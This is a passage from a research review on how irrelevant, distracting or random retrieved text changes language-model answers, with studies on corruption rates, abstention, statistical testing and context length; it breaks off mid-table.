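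More recent studies have labelled far more cases, but they often give unrelated and distracting text the same label. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts assessed 800 answers to 200 questions. Half of the answers were written with the help of retrieved passages. The experts marked a passage as relevant if it supported at least one statement that a correct answer had to contain, and only 22% of the passages did. One of the two models, Llama-3.1-8B, had more than 8% lower factual accuracy when it cited irrelevant passages than when it cited relevant ones.

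Unlike the 2017 researchers, Kim and colleagues reported how well their readers agreed. On a sample of passage labels, agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But the label "irrelevant" could mean a passage about a different illness or one about the right illness that suggests the wrong treatment. The comparison also involves different questions, and a hard question may lead to both worse passages and worse answers, even if the passages do no harm.

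Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, labelled 377 wrong answers by the first stage at which the system failed. They attributed 161 to retrieval, 93 to the model that wrote the answer, 77 to how the system split the documents and 46 to how it reordered the retrieved passages. One of their narrower categories covers irrelevant passages that confuse the model. In their example, the model was asked which stock exchange lists a company called Retail Emporium. The documents do not contain the answer, but the model replied "The New York Stock Exchange" because some highly ranked passages mentioned New York. Those passages suggest a specific wrong answer, so they are closer to distracting text than to unrelated text.

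### Two recent systems with opposite results

In *CounterRefine*, Huang and Deng (2026) built a modern system much like the 2017 one. It drafts an answer from web search results, uses the draft to search again, then keeps or revises it. They tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The second pass improved the answers to 180 questions and worsened the answers to 8.

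Most of the 8 harmful changes came from plausible evidence about a closely related fact. This is nearly the reverse of what Weissenborn and colleagues reported. One question asked who appointed Mirza Hameedullah Beg as Chief Justice of India. The draft correctly named the president, Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed, but the second search found text about the government behind the appointment, and the system changed its answer to Indira Gandhi. In another case, the system changed the founding date of a Colombian town from 1920 to 1958 because it had found the date when the town formally became a municipality.

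The system's design makes this kind of error more likely than the kind suspected in 2017. Most of the searches include the question, so the results tend to be on topic. The system also rejects a revision unless the model cites evidence that shares a word, date or number with the new answer. A revision prompted by unrelated text would usually fail that check. The 8 cases therefore provide little evidence about how unrelated text affects a reading-comprehension model without such a check.

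Off-topic passages caused most of the visible harm in a study of a maternal-health assistant that runs on a phone. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, Maurice and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model's answers to 74 questions with and without retrieved passages. A language model rated the answers against criteria written by doctors. The passages improved 11 answers, made no material difference to 52 and made 4 worse. Another 7 were worse in some respect, but the researchers could not establish that the passage was the cause.

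In 3 of the 4 harmful cases, the passage was off topic. Asked which maternal and newborn records to keep, the model received advice about nutrition and wrote about diet. A woman with rapid weight gain, swelling and a headache still got the correct advice to contact a clinic urgently, but with irrelevant advice about itching added. In the fourth case, a partly relevant passage about breastfeeding made an answer about vaccination less focused. Most of this harm was lost focus, and only the answer about diet missed the question altogether. The retriever matches words in a collection about maternal and infant health, so even its bad matches share some vocabulary with the question and are less remote than a sentence about dry ice would be.

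Okenla and colleagues counted a passage as harmful only if its content appeared in the answer. By that rule, the 8 unexplained corruptions from 2017 would probably have gone into their undetermined group. Two of the 7 answers in that group followed passages that did not fit the question, such as one about diabetes supplied for a question about convulsions. Nothing from either passage appeared in the answer, which Okenla and colleagues took as a sign that the model could ignore unsuitable text. Weissenborn and colleagues had suspected that unrelated text confused the model when answers got worse with no visible cause.

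Comparing answers with and without passages can't tell us which interpretation is right, because the prompt without passages also left out the instructions on how to use them. Keeping the instructions and swapping in a different passage would separate the effect of the passage from the effect of the instructions.

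## Evidence from counting answers before and after retrieval

Reading 25 cases by hand can suggest why a model made a mistake, but that is too few to show how often retrieval makes right answers wrong. To measure that, researchers have a model answer hundreds or thousands of questions with and without extra text, then count how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. One small model, when given text, missed about half the questions it had answered correctly without it. Two stronger models missed under 3% of the questions they had previously answered correctly when they were allowed to read more.

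### Why the starting score matters

The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that become right after a reader gets more text, and the corruption rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. If *a* is the share of answers that were right beforehand, *g* the correction rate and *h* the corruption rate, then:

net change = (1 − *a*) × *g* − *a* × *h*

In the invented table of 100 questions above, *a* is 60%, *g* is 25% and *h* is 13.3%, so the net change was 0.4 × 25 − 0.6 × 13.3, or 2 points. With the same *g* and *h*, a reader that started at 30% accuracy would gain 13.5 points, and one that started at 80% would lose 5.7 points. The gains and losses cancel when *a* = *g*/(*g* + *h*), which is about 65% here.

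The formula shows why the same retriever can help a weak model and hurt a strong one. In practice the rates would probably also differ between the two models, since the stronger one may be harder to mislead.

Researchers usually check a net change with McNemar's test, which counts only the questions where the reader went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If the text made no difference on balance, each of these changes would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 10 corrections and 8 corruptions would then occur about 81% of the time, so the 2-point gain could easily be chance.

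The result depends on the total number of changed answers as well as the difference between corrections and corruptions. On 1,000 questions, 100 corrections and 80 corruptions would again give a gain of 2 points, with a *p*-value of about 0.16. Twenty corrections and no corruptions would give the same gain with a *p*-value of about 0.000002. The test only shows whether one direction of change is more common. A system with 300 changes each way would have a *p*-value of 1, even though 300 right answers had become wrong.

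### Small models that lost half of what they knew

The highest loss rates come from Pandey's March 2026 study of small language models. It tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA. The search collection contained 500,000 passages of 100 words each, about 2% of English Wikipedia. Each model answered with no retrieved text, with passages from ordinary retrievers, and with a gold passage at the top of the list. Here "gold" meant only that the passage contained the answer string. The collection had such a passage for 756 of the 1,000 questions, and the main results cover those.

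The table gives results for the three middle-sized models with a retriever that compares meanings. It separates the questions each model answered correctly without retrieved text from the rest. The same formula gives the net changes with gold passages.

| | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions known without text | 9.0% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
| Unknown questions gained, retrieved passages | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
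| Known questions lost, retrieved passages | 64.0% | 53.6% | 51.2% |
| **Net change, retrieved passages** | **−1.6 points** | **−1.9 points** | **−3.0 points** |
| Unknown questions gained, gold passages | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known questions lost, gold passages | 57.0% | 45.6% | 41.6% |
| **Net change, gold passages** | **+4.0 points** | **+4.9 points** | **+4.2 points** |

The 7-billion-parameter model gained 6.5 points (0.815 × 8.0) and lost 9.5 (0.185 × 51.2), a net loss of about 3. At those rates, the gains and losses would have been equal if the model had known 13.5% of the questions instead of 18.5%.

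After retrieval, the smallest model got every question wrong that it had answered correctly before, but there were only 11 of these, and its replies were incoherent when it was given gold passages. Pandey tested the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on only 200 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Its score fell from 24.0% before retrieval to between 16.5% and 17.5% after, depending on the retriever.

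Gold passages did a surprising amount of harm. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 41.6% of its known answers even though the passages contained the answer string. Pandey concluded that, below that size, the mere presence of text causes the harm, because the difference between gold and retrieved passages was not statistically significant for the two smaller models. But the groups of known questions were small, and all three models lost fewer answers with gold passages than with retrieved ones, by 7.0, 8.0 and 9.6 percentage points. The quality of the text probably mattered somewhat at every size.

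### How much of that loss is real?

Some of these lost answers were probably correct but marked wrong, because Pandey scored replies by exact match, which rejects a correct answer given in a longer sentence. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) shows how much format alone can change a score. In its self-correction tests, the model Hy3 scored 8 points higher on a set of mathematics problems and 27.5 points higher on a multiple-choice test, although no change was measured in the content of its answers.

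In Pandey's study, verbose or partly matching answers made up 7% to 8% of the failures with gold passages. Refusals made up another 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures. One of the smaller models replied that it could not determine from the context who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, although the passage named Andrew Lloyd Webber. The default prompt was an instruction to answer from the context, which could lead a model to refuse a question it could answer correctly without retrieval.

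If the same shares applied to known questions, refusals would account for about 10 of the 41.6 points and wording for about 3, leaving 28 or 29. This is only a rough estimate, because about nine-tenths of the failures were on unknown questions, and a model that already knows an answer might be more likely to put it in a long sentence.

Pandey also tried a prompt that let the model fall back on its own knowledge, but it hardly helped. On 200 questions, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 12.5% with this prompt, 12.0% with the stricter one and 19.5% with no retrieved text. Refusals made up only 7% of that model's failures, so the test is weak evidence about the 7-billion-parameter model, which refused much more often.

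Abstention varies even more among newer models. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave four models passages that were likely to be on topic but lacked the answer. Gemma abstained in 57.8% of its responses and Nemotron in 0.6%. Each model was asked only questions it had previously got wrong, and most prompts also included its earlier wrong answer, so these figures don't measure how often irrelevant text makes a model lose a correct answer. But if an experiment counts every abstention as an error, two models that abstain at very different rates could appear equally easy to mislead.

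The way Pandey selected known questions also inflates the loss. A question counted as known after one correct reply, so the group includes lucky guesses. Because the known group starts at 100% by definition and the unknown group at zero, instability in the answers can only lower the first score and raise the second. This inflates both the loss and gain rates, but the effects should roughly cancel in the net change.

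Pandey did not repeat the runs without text, so the size of this effect is unknown, but Ning's repeated runs with a different model suggest that it could be large. Setting a model's temperature to zero, which should make it pick the most likely word every time, does not completely prevent such changes. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Many of these outputs may have differed only in wording.

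Repeating runs on the same day may not be enough either. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a case in which the model gave the same verdicts in 9 of 10 runs at temperature zero, then the opposite answer in all three runs six days later. An experimenter who collects all the answers without retrieved text one week and all the answers with it the next could mistake such a shift for an effect of retrieval.

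Together, scoring, refusals and instability could plausibly account for about half of the 41.6 points. They would have to be much larger than these figures suggest to account for all 41.6.

### Two stronger models that could choose to read more

Diehl and Lim (2026) found a much lower loss rate in a September 2026 test, reported in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*. They tested two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini, on 1,000 questions from each of three collections that require facts from several paragraphs. Every question came with 10 or 20 paragraphs. The model first saw only their titles and chose up to six to read. A separate call to the same model then answered from the question and the text of those paragraphs, without seeing any earlier reasoning.

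In an extra experiment, a model reviewed the text it had read for each of the 6,000 answers, then either kept its answer or read up to two more paragraphs and answered again. Exact matches rose from 54.03% to 56.17%. Of the answers that had not matched, 211 (about 7.7%) became exact matches, while 83 of the original exact matches (2.56%) no longer matched. McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

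The 2.56% is a share of all 3,242 questions the model had answered exactly, but the model requested more text on only 1,260 of them, so the other answers were never at risk. The 83 losses are about 6.6% of those 1,260. Among the wrong answers for which the model requested more text, about 12.7% were corrected.

Diehl and Lim also repeated the final call with the same text for 1,248 wrong answers where the system had missed a necessary paragraph. Seventeen (1.36%) became exact matches, whereas supplying the missing paragraphs made 335 exact. They did not repeat the call for right answers. If those were equally unstable, about 17 of the 1,260 would have changed without any new text, so most of the 83 losses would still need another explanation.

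This result is so different from Pandey's because the rates differ, not because the starting scores do. At Pandey's rates for the 7-billion-parameter model, a reader that was right 54% of the time would lose about 24 points. At Diehl and Lim's rates, one that was right 18.5% of the time would gain almost 6. Several parts of the experiments could have contributed to the difference in rates.

One difference between the two tests is how the prompt changed. Pandey's models first answered a bare question, then the question with passages and instructions for using them. In the other test, both answers came from the same kind of prompt, which already included documents. If that kind of prompt made a model write long sentences or refuse to answer, it would have done so both times, and the comparison would not show the effect.

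The added text was also better, because the model chose paragraphs by title from a small set that contained the evidence. In about half the cases where it asked for more, it had missed a necessary paragraph. In Pandey's study, the five best matches contained the answer string for only 28.2% of Natural Questions and 20.8% of HotpotQA questions. Finally, the two commercial models are probably much more capable than Pandey's, which ran with their parameters compressed to four bits each. Neither study varied these factors separately, so we cannot tell how much each one mattered.

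Further reading helped least on 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of the three collections, where only 30 of Haiku 4.5's 398 errors involved a necessary paragraph that it had not read. The model still asked to read more on 21% of the questions, and its exact-match score fell by 0.2 points.

In the same collection, Diehl and Lim compared their selective system with one that reads all the supplied paragraphs and answers in a single call. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, their system read about 3 of the 10 paragraphs, which included 98% of the necessary ones with Haiku 4.5 and 94% with GPT-4.1 Mini. Reading all 10 lowered F1 by 5.6 points with Haiku 4.5 and 6.2 points with GPT-4.1 Mini. The selective system already had nearly all the evidence, so the extra paragraphs are the most likely cause of the drop. On HotpotQA, where GPT-4.1 Mini had missed more of the evidence, reading everything raised its F1 by 3.1 points.

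### Losing a passage and losing an answer

A reading model can also lose a right answer when retrieval takes useful text away. A better retriever will find relevant passages for more questions overall than the one it replaces, but it will probably miss some that the old one found. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, October 2026) counted both kinds of change when three neural retrievers, BGE, E5 and SPLADE, replaced BM25, a standard word-matching method.

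On HotpotQA, BM25 put at least one relevant passage in its top ten for 6,484 of 7,405 questions. E5 did so for 7,073, but it failed on 156 questions where BM25 had succeeded. The other two retrievers failed on 143 and 125 such questions. These counts don't show how many answers changed, since a reading model might still answer correctly without the passages or might have been wrong even with them.

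Irankhah and Arif therefore gave both sets of ten passages to a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5. Of the questions that had lost their relevant passage, 16.8% went from a right answer to a wrong one with BGE, 21.2% with E5 and 15.2% with SPLADE. In equally large control groups, drawn from questions for which both retrievers had found a relevant passage, the figures were 6.3%, 1.3% and 7.2%.

These percentages use all the questions as the denominator, including the majority that the reader had answered wrongly with BM25's passages. Limiting the count to answers that were right beforehand gives a very different picture:

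| New retriever | Right answers lost when the relevant passage was missing | Right answers lost when a relevant passage remained |
|---|---|---|
| BGE | 24 of 24 | 9 of 29 |
| E5 | 33 of 35 | 2 of 44 |
| SPLADE | 19 of 20 | 9 of 32 |

Without the relevant passage, the model got almost every question wrong that it had answered correctly with it. This was mostly because the evidence was missing, which suggests that this model relied more on the passages than on what it had learned in training.

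The controls are more informative about the effect of accompanying text. They still had a relevant passage, but many of the passages around it had presumably changed. Of the reader's 105 right answers, 20 became wrong, while 34 answers that had been wrong became right. Changing the neighbouring text may therefore have been enough to alter quite a few answers.

The control losses have two other possible explanations. First, some controls may have lost one of the two passages that HotpotQA questions usually need, because a control had to keep only one. When Irankhah and Arif required every relevant passage to be in the top ten, the new retrievers failed on 12.3% to 17.3% of the questions for which BM25 had succeeded. Second, some of the 20 losses may be abstentions, because the prompt let the model reply "unknown", which counted as wrong. The counts are also small, and E5's controls did far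 better than the others.

### Frontier models in 2026

Good counts of the strongest current models' answers with and without supplied text are rare, but *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) provides a large set. Epstein, a general practitioner in Melbourne, wrote 142 questions about the rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Twenty-eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered each question first without any supplied text and then with the exact rule.

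Epstein compared 3,398 pairs of answers from before and after retrieval, excluding questions that a model had declined and a few that did not suit the comparison. In 684 pairs the answer went from wrong to right, and in 26 it went from right to wrong. These were about 89% of the initially wrong answers and about 1% of the initially right ones. Two identical runs of one model disagreed on 8 of 284 answers, or 2.8%, so ordinary variation could explain all 26 changes from right to wrong.

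This test shows what happens when retrieval works perfectly, since the supplied text was always the rule that settled the question. Ten of the models also answered with live web search, which returns less tidy material, and all ten improved, scoring between 84% and 95%. Epstein had expected search to do harm on questions where the easiest answer to find online was outdated or from another country, but it did not. Some corruptions could still have occurred, because these are overall scores.

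As models improve, even a low corruption rate can cancel the gain from extra text. GPT-6 Astra answered 92% of Epstein's questions correctly with no text. Extra text could raise that by at most 8 points, and a corruption rate of 8.7% would cancel the whole gain.

In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested twelve frontier models on questions about how land had changed, with and without four decades of satellite data. The data improved all twelve models' scores on questions they could answer by calculation. The team then altered one satellite's readings in 22 cases and left the other satellites' readings unchanged. As a result, 53.5% of the previously correct answers changed to wrong ones that matched the altered readings, although the models could have detected the problem by comparing satellites. The test used false measurements rather than irrelevant text, but it shows that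 models can lose many correct answers when given misleading material, even if they lose very few when given good material.

Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as right beforehand only if the model got it right in all three runs, which removes many lucky guesses. As a placebo, they also deleted 5% of the clear images at random to see how much answers vary when nothing important changes. Similar controls would have made the other before-and-after counts easier to interpret.

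### Adding passages one at a time

Counting answers before and after retrieval can show that retrieval changed an answer, but not which feature of the text caused the change. Adding passages introduces differences in topic, length, names, position and accompanying instructions all at once. Oh and Thorne (2023), in *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering*, narrowed the possible causes by giving an older kind of reader one more passage at a time. This reader processed each passage separately with the question before combining the results, so the order of the passages made no difference.

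The researchers gave the reader model the highest-ranked passage, then added the others one at a time, up to 100, and recorded at each step whether the answer was right. If an answer went from right to wrong, they classed the latest passage as damaging. On Natural Questions, the model answered 52.5% of the questions correctly with all 100 passages, but it had answered 62.3% correctly at some step. On TriviaQA, the figures were 72.3% and 77.7%.

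Part of this gap arises because checking the answer after every passage gives the reader up to 100 chances to be right. A reader that changed its answer at random would also do better by that measure. Exact-match scoring also counted some losses that weren't real. Oh and Thorne read 100 cases in which a passage had apparently overturned a right answer. In 51, the new answer was acceptable or the reference answer was at fault, for example because the question had several correct answers. The other 49 were real errors.

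In 67.7% of 1,091 cases, the model's new answer came from the damaging passage itself. That looks more like distraction by a rival answer than confusion by unrelated text, although some of the new answers were probably acceptable. Oh and Thorne trained three classifiers to separate damaging passages from helpful ones, but none was more accurate than labelling every passage helpful.

In a smaller test in the same paper, Oh and Thorne compared kinds of text directly. They gave the reader a gold passage for each of 2,539 questions, then added up to four others. Some were random, and the rest shared many words with the question but lacked the answer.

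| Passages added to the gold passage | Right answers overturned by random passages | Right answers overturned by passages with similar wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 15.9% |

Adding random passages caused this reader model to get some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. When four passages were added, those that resembled the question changed about eight times as many right answers to wrong ones as random passages did.

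## Experiments that add unrelated text

Oh and Thorne's test with random passages is a controlled insertion. The experimenter keeps the question, model and instructions the same, adds unrelated text, and compares the answers. The text usually comes from a random part of the same collection or from the search results for another question. Because the text is chosen at random, hard questions are no more likely than easy ones to get bad passages. If the model gets more answers wrong with the added text, misleading evidence is unlikely to be the cause.

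Adding unrelated text to a prompt that contains a gold passage tests whether the model can still find and use the evidence. When the prompt contains only unrelated text, the experiment tests whether the model will still rely on what it learned in training. Models have done much better on the first test than on the second.

### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school arithmetic problems and inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she needs 8 more. The inserted sentence could be on topic, such as one saying that Jeanne's neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day, or off topic, such as one giving somebody's shoe size. The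 team tested two OpenAI models from 2022 on 4,000 of these altered problems.

When code-davinci-002 wrote out its reasoning step by step, it solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Its accuracy fell by about 32 points, to 63.1%, when the added sentence was on topic, and by about 14 points, to 80.7%, when it was off topic. The other model, text-davinci-003, fell from 80.0% to 63.3% with on-topic sentences and to 72.9% with off-topic ones.

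The 14-point loss is large, but the added sentences, such as the remark about shoe sizes, were more closely related to the problems than a sentence about dry ice is to California's minimum wage. Many mentioned a relative or neighbour of a person in the problem, and most contained a number. For code-davinci-002, accuracy was 68.3% when the sentence shared a name with the problem and 76.6% when it did not. School arithmetic problems also rarely contain unnecessary numbers, so trying to use every number is a somewhat reasonable strategy for a model.

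In another problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, which comes to $48 a year. The researchers added that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. When the prompt led the model to break the problem into smaller questions, it used ten months as the interval for Maria's soap and reached $960. When the prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning, the model answered $96, which does not use the ten months. The added sentence is the obvious source of the first mistake, but the second is more like the unexplained corruptions of 2017.

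The added sentence made a correct answer less likely, but when Shi and colleagues had the model write 20 solutions to each altered problem, at least one was correct for 99.7% of the problems. Taking the most common of the 20 answers raised accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised the accuracy of a single solution to 77.8%.

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built artificial arithmetic problems in which they could precisely control the irrelevant material. This material affected both which steps the models chose and how accurately they did the arithmetic.

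### When somebody chooses the sentence

An average over many sentences understates the harm that somebody could do by picking the worst one for each problem. Shi and colleagues tried about 40 sentences on each of 100 problems, without searching for especially damaging ones. The average error rate of code-davinci-002 was 27.6%, but on 94 of the problems it gave a wrong answer with at least one sentence.

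With off-topic sentences alone, the average error rate was 19.3%, and the model failed at least once on 67 of the 100 problems. That count is high partly because each problem was tested with roughly 21 off-topic sentences. If each sentence had independently caused an error 19.3% of the time, the model would have made no errors on only about 1% of problems. It made none on 33%, so the errors were concentrated in certain problems.

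Taking the most common of 20 solutions reduced the average error rate to 11.9% across all the sentences, but 70 of the 100 problems still had at least one failure. An attacker who tailored sentences to a particular model could probably cause more errors than this fixed pool did. But current models are far more reliable at school arithmetic than those from 2022, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the same sentences would affect them.

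### Random passages that seemed to help

Cuconasu and colleagues reported almost the opposite result for factual questions. They gave small language models questions from Natural Questions, each with the passage containing the answer, and added either distracting passages or passages drawn at random from a collection of 21 million. Distracting passages lowered accuracy, but random ones raised it by up to 35% in some arrangements. The researchers suspected that the extra text kept the model's attention from concentrating on too few words.

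The experiment's settings may have produced much of the gain. The prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if none of the documents contained it, and the software stopped every reply after 15 tokens. A reply that began with "According to the document provided, the answer to the question is" would be cut off before it reached the answer. If random passages made replies shorter, they could raise the score without improving the model's reading of the gold passage. The experimenters also gave chat models the prompt as plain text, without the format used to train them.

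Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiment and got the same effect with the original settings. They then used the proper chat format, allowed 100 tokens for the reply, and tried new instructions without the five-token limit. These changes improved the models' results with the gold passage alone, and the advantage of adding random passages disappeared for several newer models and became much smaller for Llama 3. Cut-off or malformed replies accounted for a substantial share of the errors.

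So random text probably does not help models read in general, though that doesn't mean it harms them. The original result still suggests that any harm was small in those arrangements, but it is a net figure, and a gain from better-formatted replies could have hidden some corrupted answers.

### A random document and nothing else

The most detailed experiment on unrelated text is in Yeh and Li's *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026). They tested Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B on 200 questions from each of four collections: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA (questions about obscure people and things) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning).

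Each model first answered the questions with no documents, which separated those it could answer without help from those it couldn't. The researchers then retrieved 20 documents of 256 words for each question and had GPT-5 label each document as relevant, distracting or neither. They used documents retrieved for a different question in the same collection as the random documents.

One question was who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967. The relevant document names Jimi Hendrix. The distracting document is about the festival but doesn't mention him, and the random one is about the casting of Hollywood films. In the first part of the experiment, each prompt contained only one document.

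Yeh and Li tested Gemma and Llama in two versions. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow instructions and behave like an assistant. The table shows Gemma's results on the 150 TriviaQA questions that it could answer unaided:

| Version and document | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, relevant | 92.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
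| Base, distracting | 79.5% | 15.8% | 4.7% |
| Base, random | 89.4% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| Instruction-tuned, relevant | 90.4% | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| Instruction-tuned, distracting | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% |
| Instruction-tuned, random | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

Yeh and Li found that with a random document, the instruction-tuned model lost nearly all of its correct answers but rarely replaced them with false ones. Its corruption rate was 0.7%, compared with 29.7% for distracting documents. Its accuracy was lower with random documents (1.7%) than with distracting ones (8.5%), so counting only correct answers would have made random text look worse.

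Across the four collections, the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama wrongly answered 0.3% to 6.1% of known questions when given a random document, and 19.7% to 52.7% when given a distracting one. Their abstention rates varied more. Given a random document, Llama abstained on 58.8% of the TriviaQA questions it knew and 98.8% of the PopQA questions it knew. Yeh and Li reported only the share of right answers for Qwen, which was 33.9% on TriviaQA with a random document and 48.8% with a distracting one.

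The base models' error rates are harder to interpret because the paper does not report how often these models answered the known questions correctly without a document. With random documents, their error rates on those questions ranged from 6.8% to 25.5%. The questions may have been labelled as known or unknown based on the instruction-tuned versions' answers. With only a random document, base Gemma correctly answered 15.6% of the TriviaQA questions labelled as unknown, and the document is very unlikely to have supplied those answers. Some of the base models' errors may therefore have been on questions they could not have answered without a document. Still, the base models gave more wrong answers with distracting documents than with random ones in all eight comparisons.

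### Did the models have permission to abstain?

Whether 97.6% abstention is a failure depends on the prompt. Yeh and Li published their prompts for judging answers and classifying documents, but not the one for answering questions. Their judging prompt's example of abstention is a reply that the document does not contain enough information. If the answering prompt told the model to rely on the document, that reply would be accurate and would follow the instructions. If the prompt presented the document only as optional help, the model should have ignored the passage about film casting and answered "Jimi Hendrix".

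A researcher could test this by running the same documents with several prompts, including one that tells the model to answer from memory when the document doesn't help. Pandey tried such an instruction and it barely helped, but the model was small and seldom refused to answer even without it.

When a model abstains when given irrelevant text, the user loses an answer that the model could have given. The base model kept most of these answers, so Yeh and Li attribute the abstention to instruction tuning, which they say suppresses the model's own knowledge in that case. But instruction tuning also teaches a model to follow its prompt, and without the prompt we can't tell how much of the abstention came from following it.

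### What the added text changes inside the model

Yeh and Li also examined how the documents affected the models' internal state. A transformer revises its vector for each token of the prompt in a series of layers. After the last layer, the vector for the final token of the prompt determines the probabilities for the first token of the reply. The researchers compared this vector with and without a document using cosine similarity:

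cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A low value means the document has moved the model far from the state it was in with the question alone.

In the instruction-tuned models, an irrelevant document often changed this state more than a distracting or relevant document did. The more the state changed, the more often the model abstained. The change was much smaller in the base models, which seldom abstained on TriviaQA. Yeh and Li concluded that instruction-tuned models detect that the text is useless and switch to refusing to answer.

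That is plausible, but some link between drift and abstention was almost inevitable, because a model about to write "The document does not mention" needs a different final vector from one about to write "Jimi". The drift could just reflect the abstention rather than cause it. A stronger test would be to move the vector back towards its original position and see whether the right answer returned.

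The earlier layers are more informative because they come before the model selects its first word. In Llama, the vectors for all three kinds of document overlapped at layer 12. By layer 23, the vectors for random documents had formed a separate group, while those for relevant and distracting documents remained mixed until about layer 35 and never separated completely. The model evidently detects an off-topic document more easily than it detects that an on-topic document lacks the answer. This fits its behaviour, since it mostly abstained with random documents but often gave wrong answers with distracting ones.

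### Unrelated text next to the evidence

In the second part of the experiment, Yeh and Li gave each model one relevant document and three others, in shuffled order. The relevant document kept the final vector close to its position when that document was given alone, whether the other three were random or distracting. To check this for distracting documents, they trained a simple classifier to detect them from the vector. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question collection, its accuracy was between 46% and 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

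The answers were much steadier too. The averages below give equal weight to each of the 12 combinations:

| Added to one relevant document | Change in accuracy, known questions | Change in accuracy, unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Three random documents | −2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Three distracting documents | −5.5 points | −13.7 points |

Most of the loss from random documents came from Gemma, which lost 14.4 points on the StrategyQA questions it could already answer. Llama's and Qwen's scores changed very little on average. These are net changes that count abstentions as losses. Even so, the results agree fairly well with Oh and Thorne's finding that random passages did little harm to a much older kind of reading model.

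Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, got a very different result in March 2026. They tested several retrieval methods with Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions, first with ten retrieved documents and then with ten random documents from the same database added. The table gives the results for the simplest method:

| Task | No documents | Ten retrieved | Ten retrieved and ten random |
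|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a piece of code | 88% | 86% | 85% |
| Matching a code change to its description | 21% | 76% | 22% |
| Checking a claim made in conversation | 47% | 72% | 47% |

On the last two tasks, the random documents eliminated the benefit of retrieval. Nguyen and colleagues inferred from the first task that models are less sensitive to irrelevant text when they already store a lot of knowledge. But retrieval had not improved the score on that task, so the random documents had no benefit to remove.

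The result for claims may partly reflect abstention. The options were "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information", and the prompt told the model to use only the provided context. A model that failed to find the evidence in a cluttered set of documents could reasonably choose "not enough information", which would count as wrong whenever the reference was one of the other two. Nguyen and colleagues did not report how often the model chose that option. In the code-matching task, the "random" documents were also code, so some of them may have been closer to distracting text than to unrelated text.

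Both scores also fell almost exactly to their levels with no documents, which is suspicious. If the model had still been using the useful passages and was misled by the unrelated text only sometimes, it should have kept part of the gain. Perhaps the useful passages no longer reached it. In one of the other methods, the software cuts the combined text to 4,000 tokens, which could remove evidence. Truncation can't be the whole explanation, because a method that processes each document separately had similar losses.

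In a cleaner test, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the entire database with health documents, so nothing the retriever found could help. A 3-billion-parameter model using the simplest method scored 80% on the code-completion task, compared with 81% without documents. On 200 claims from conversations, it scored 24% with the documents and 27% without them. Random guessing would score about 33% on the claims, so the documents could not have made this model much worse at that task.

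### How much of the harm is just length?

Adding irrelevant text also makes the prompt longer. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (October 2025), Du, Tian and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of irrelevant content. They put the information needed for a task at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them.

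In a separate test, the models had to copy out the information and the question word for word, to check that they could still find them. Llama-3.1-8B did this perfectly for 97% of a set of general-knowledge questions, with or without the filler. Its accuracy in answering them still fell from 63.2% to 39.0% when the filler was essays by the investor Paul Graham.

The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which contain almost nothing that could distract a model. In a third condition, they masked the filler, which means that the software prevented the model from attending to it at all. The model then had access to exactly the same words as in the short prompt, but the information and the question were 30,000 positions apart. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost with 30,000 tokens of filler:

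| Task | Llama: essays | Llama: spaces | Llama: masked | Mistral: essays | Mistral: spaces | Mistral: masked |
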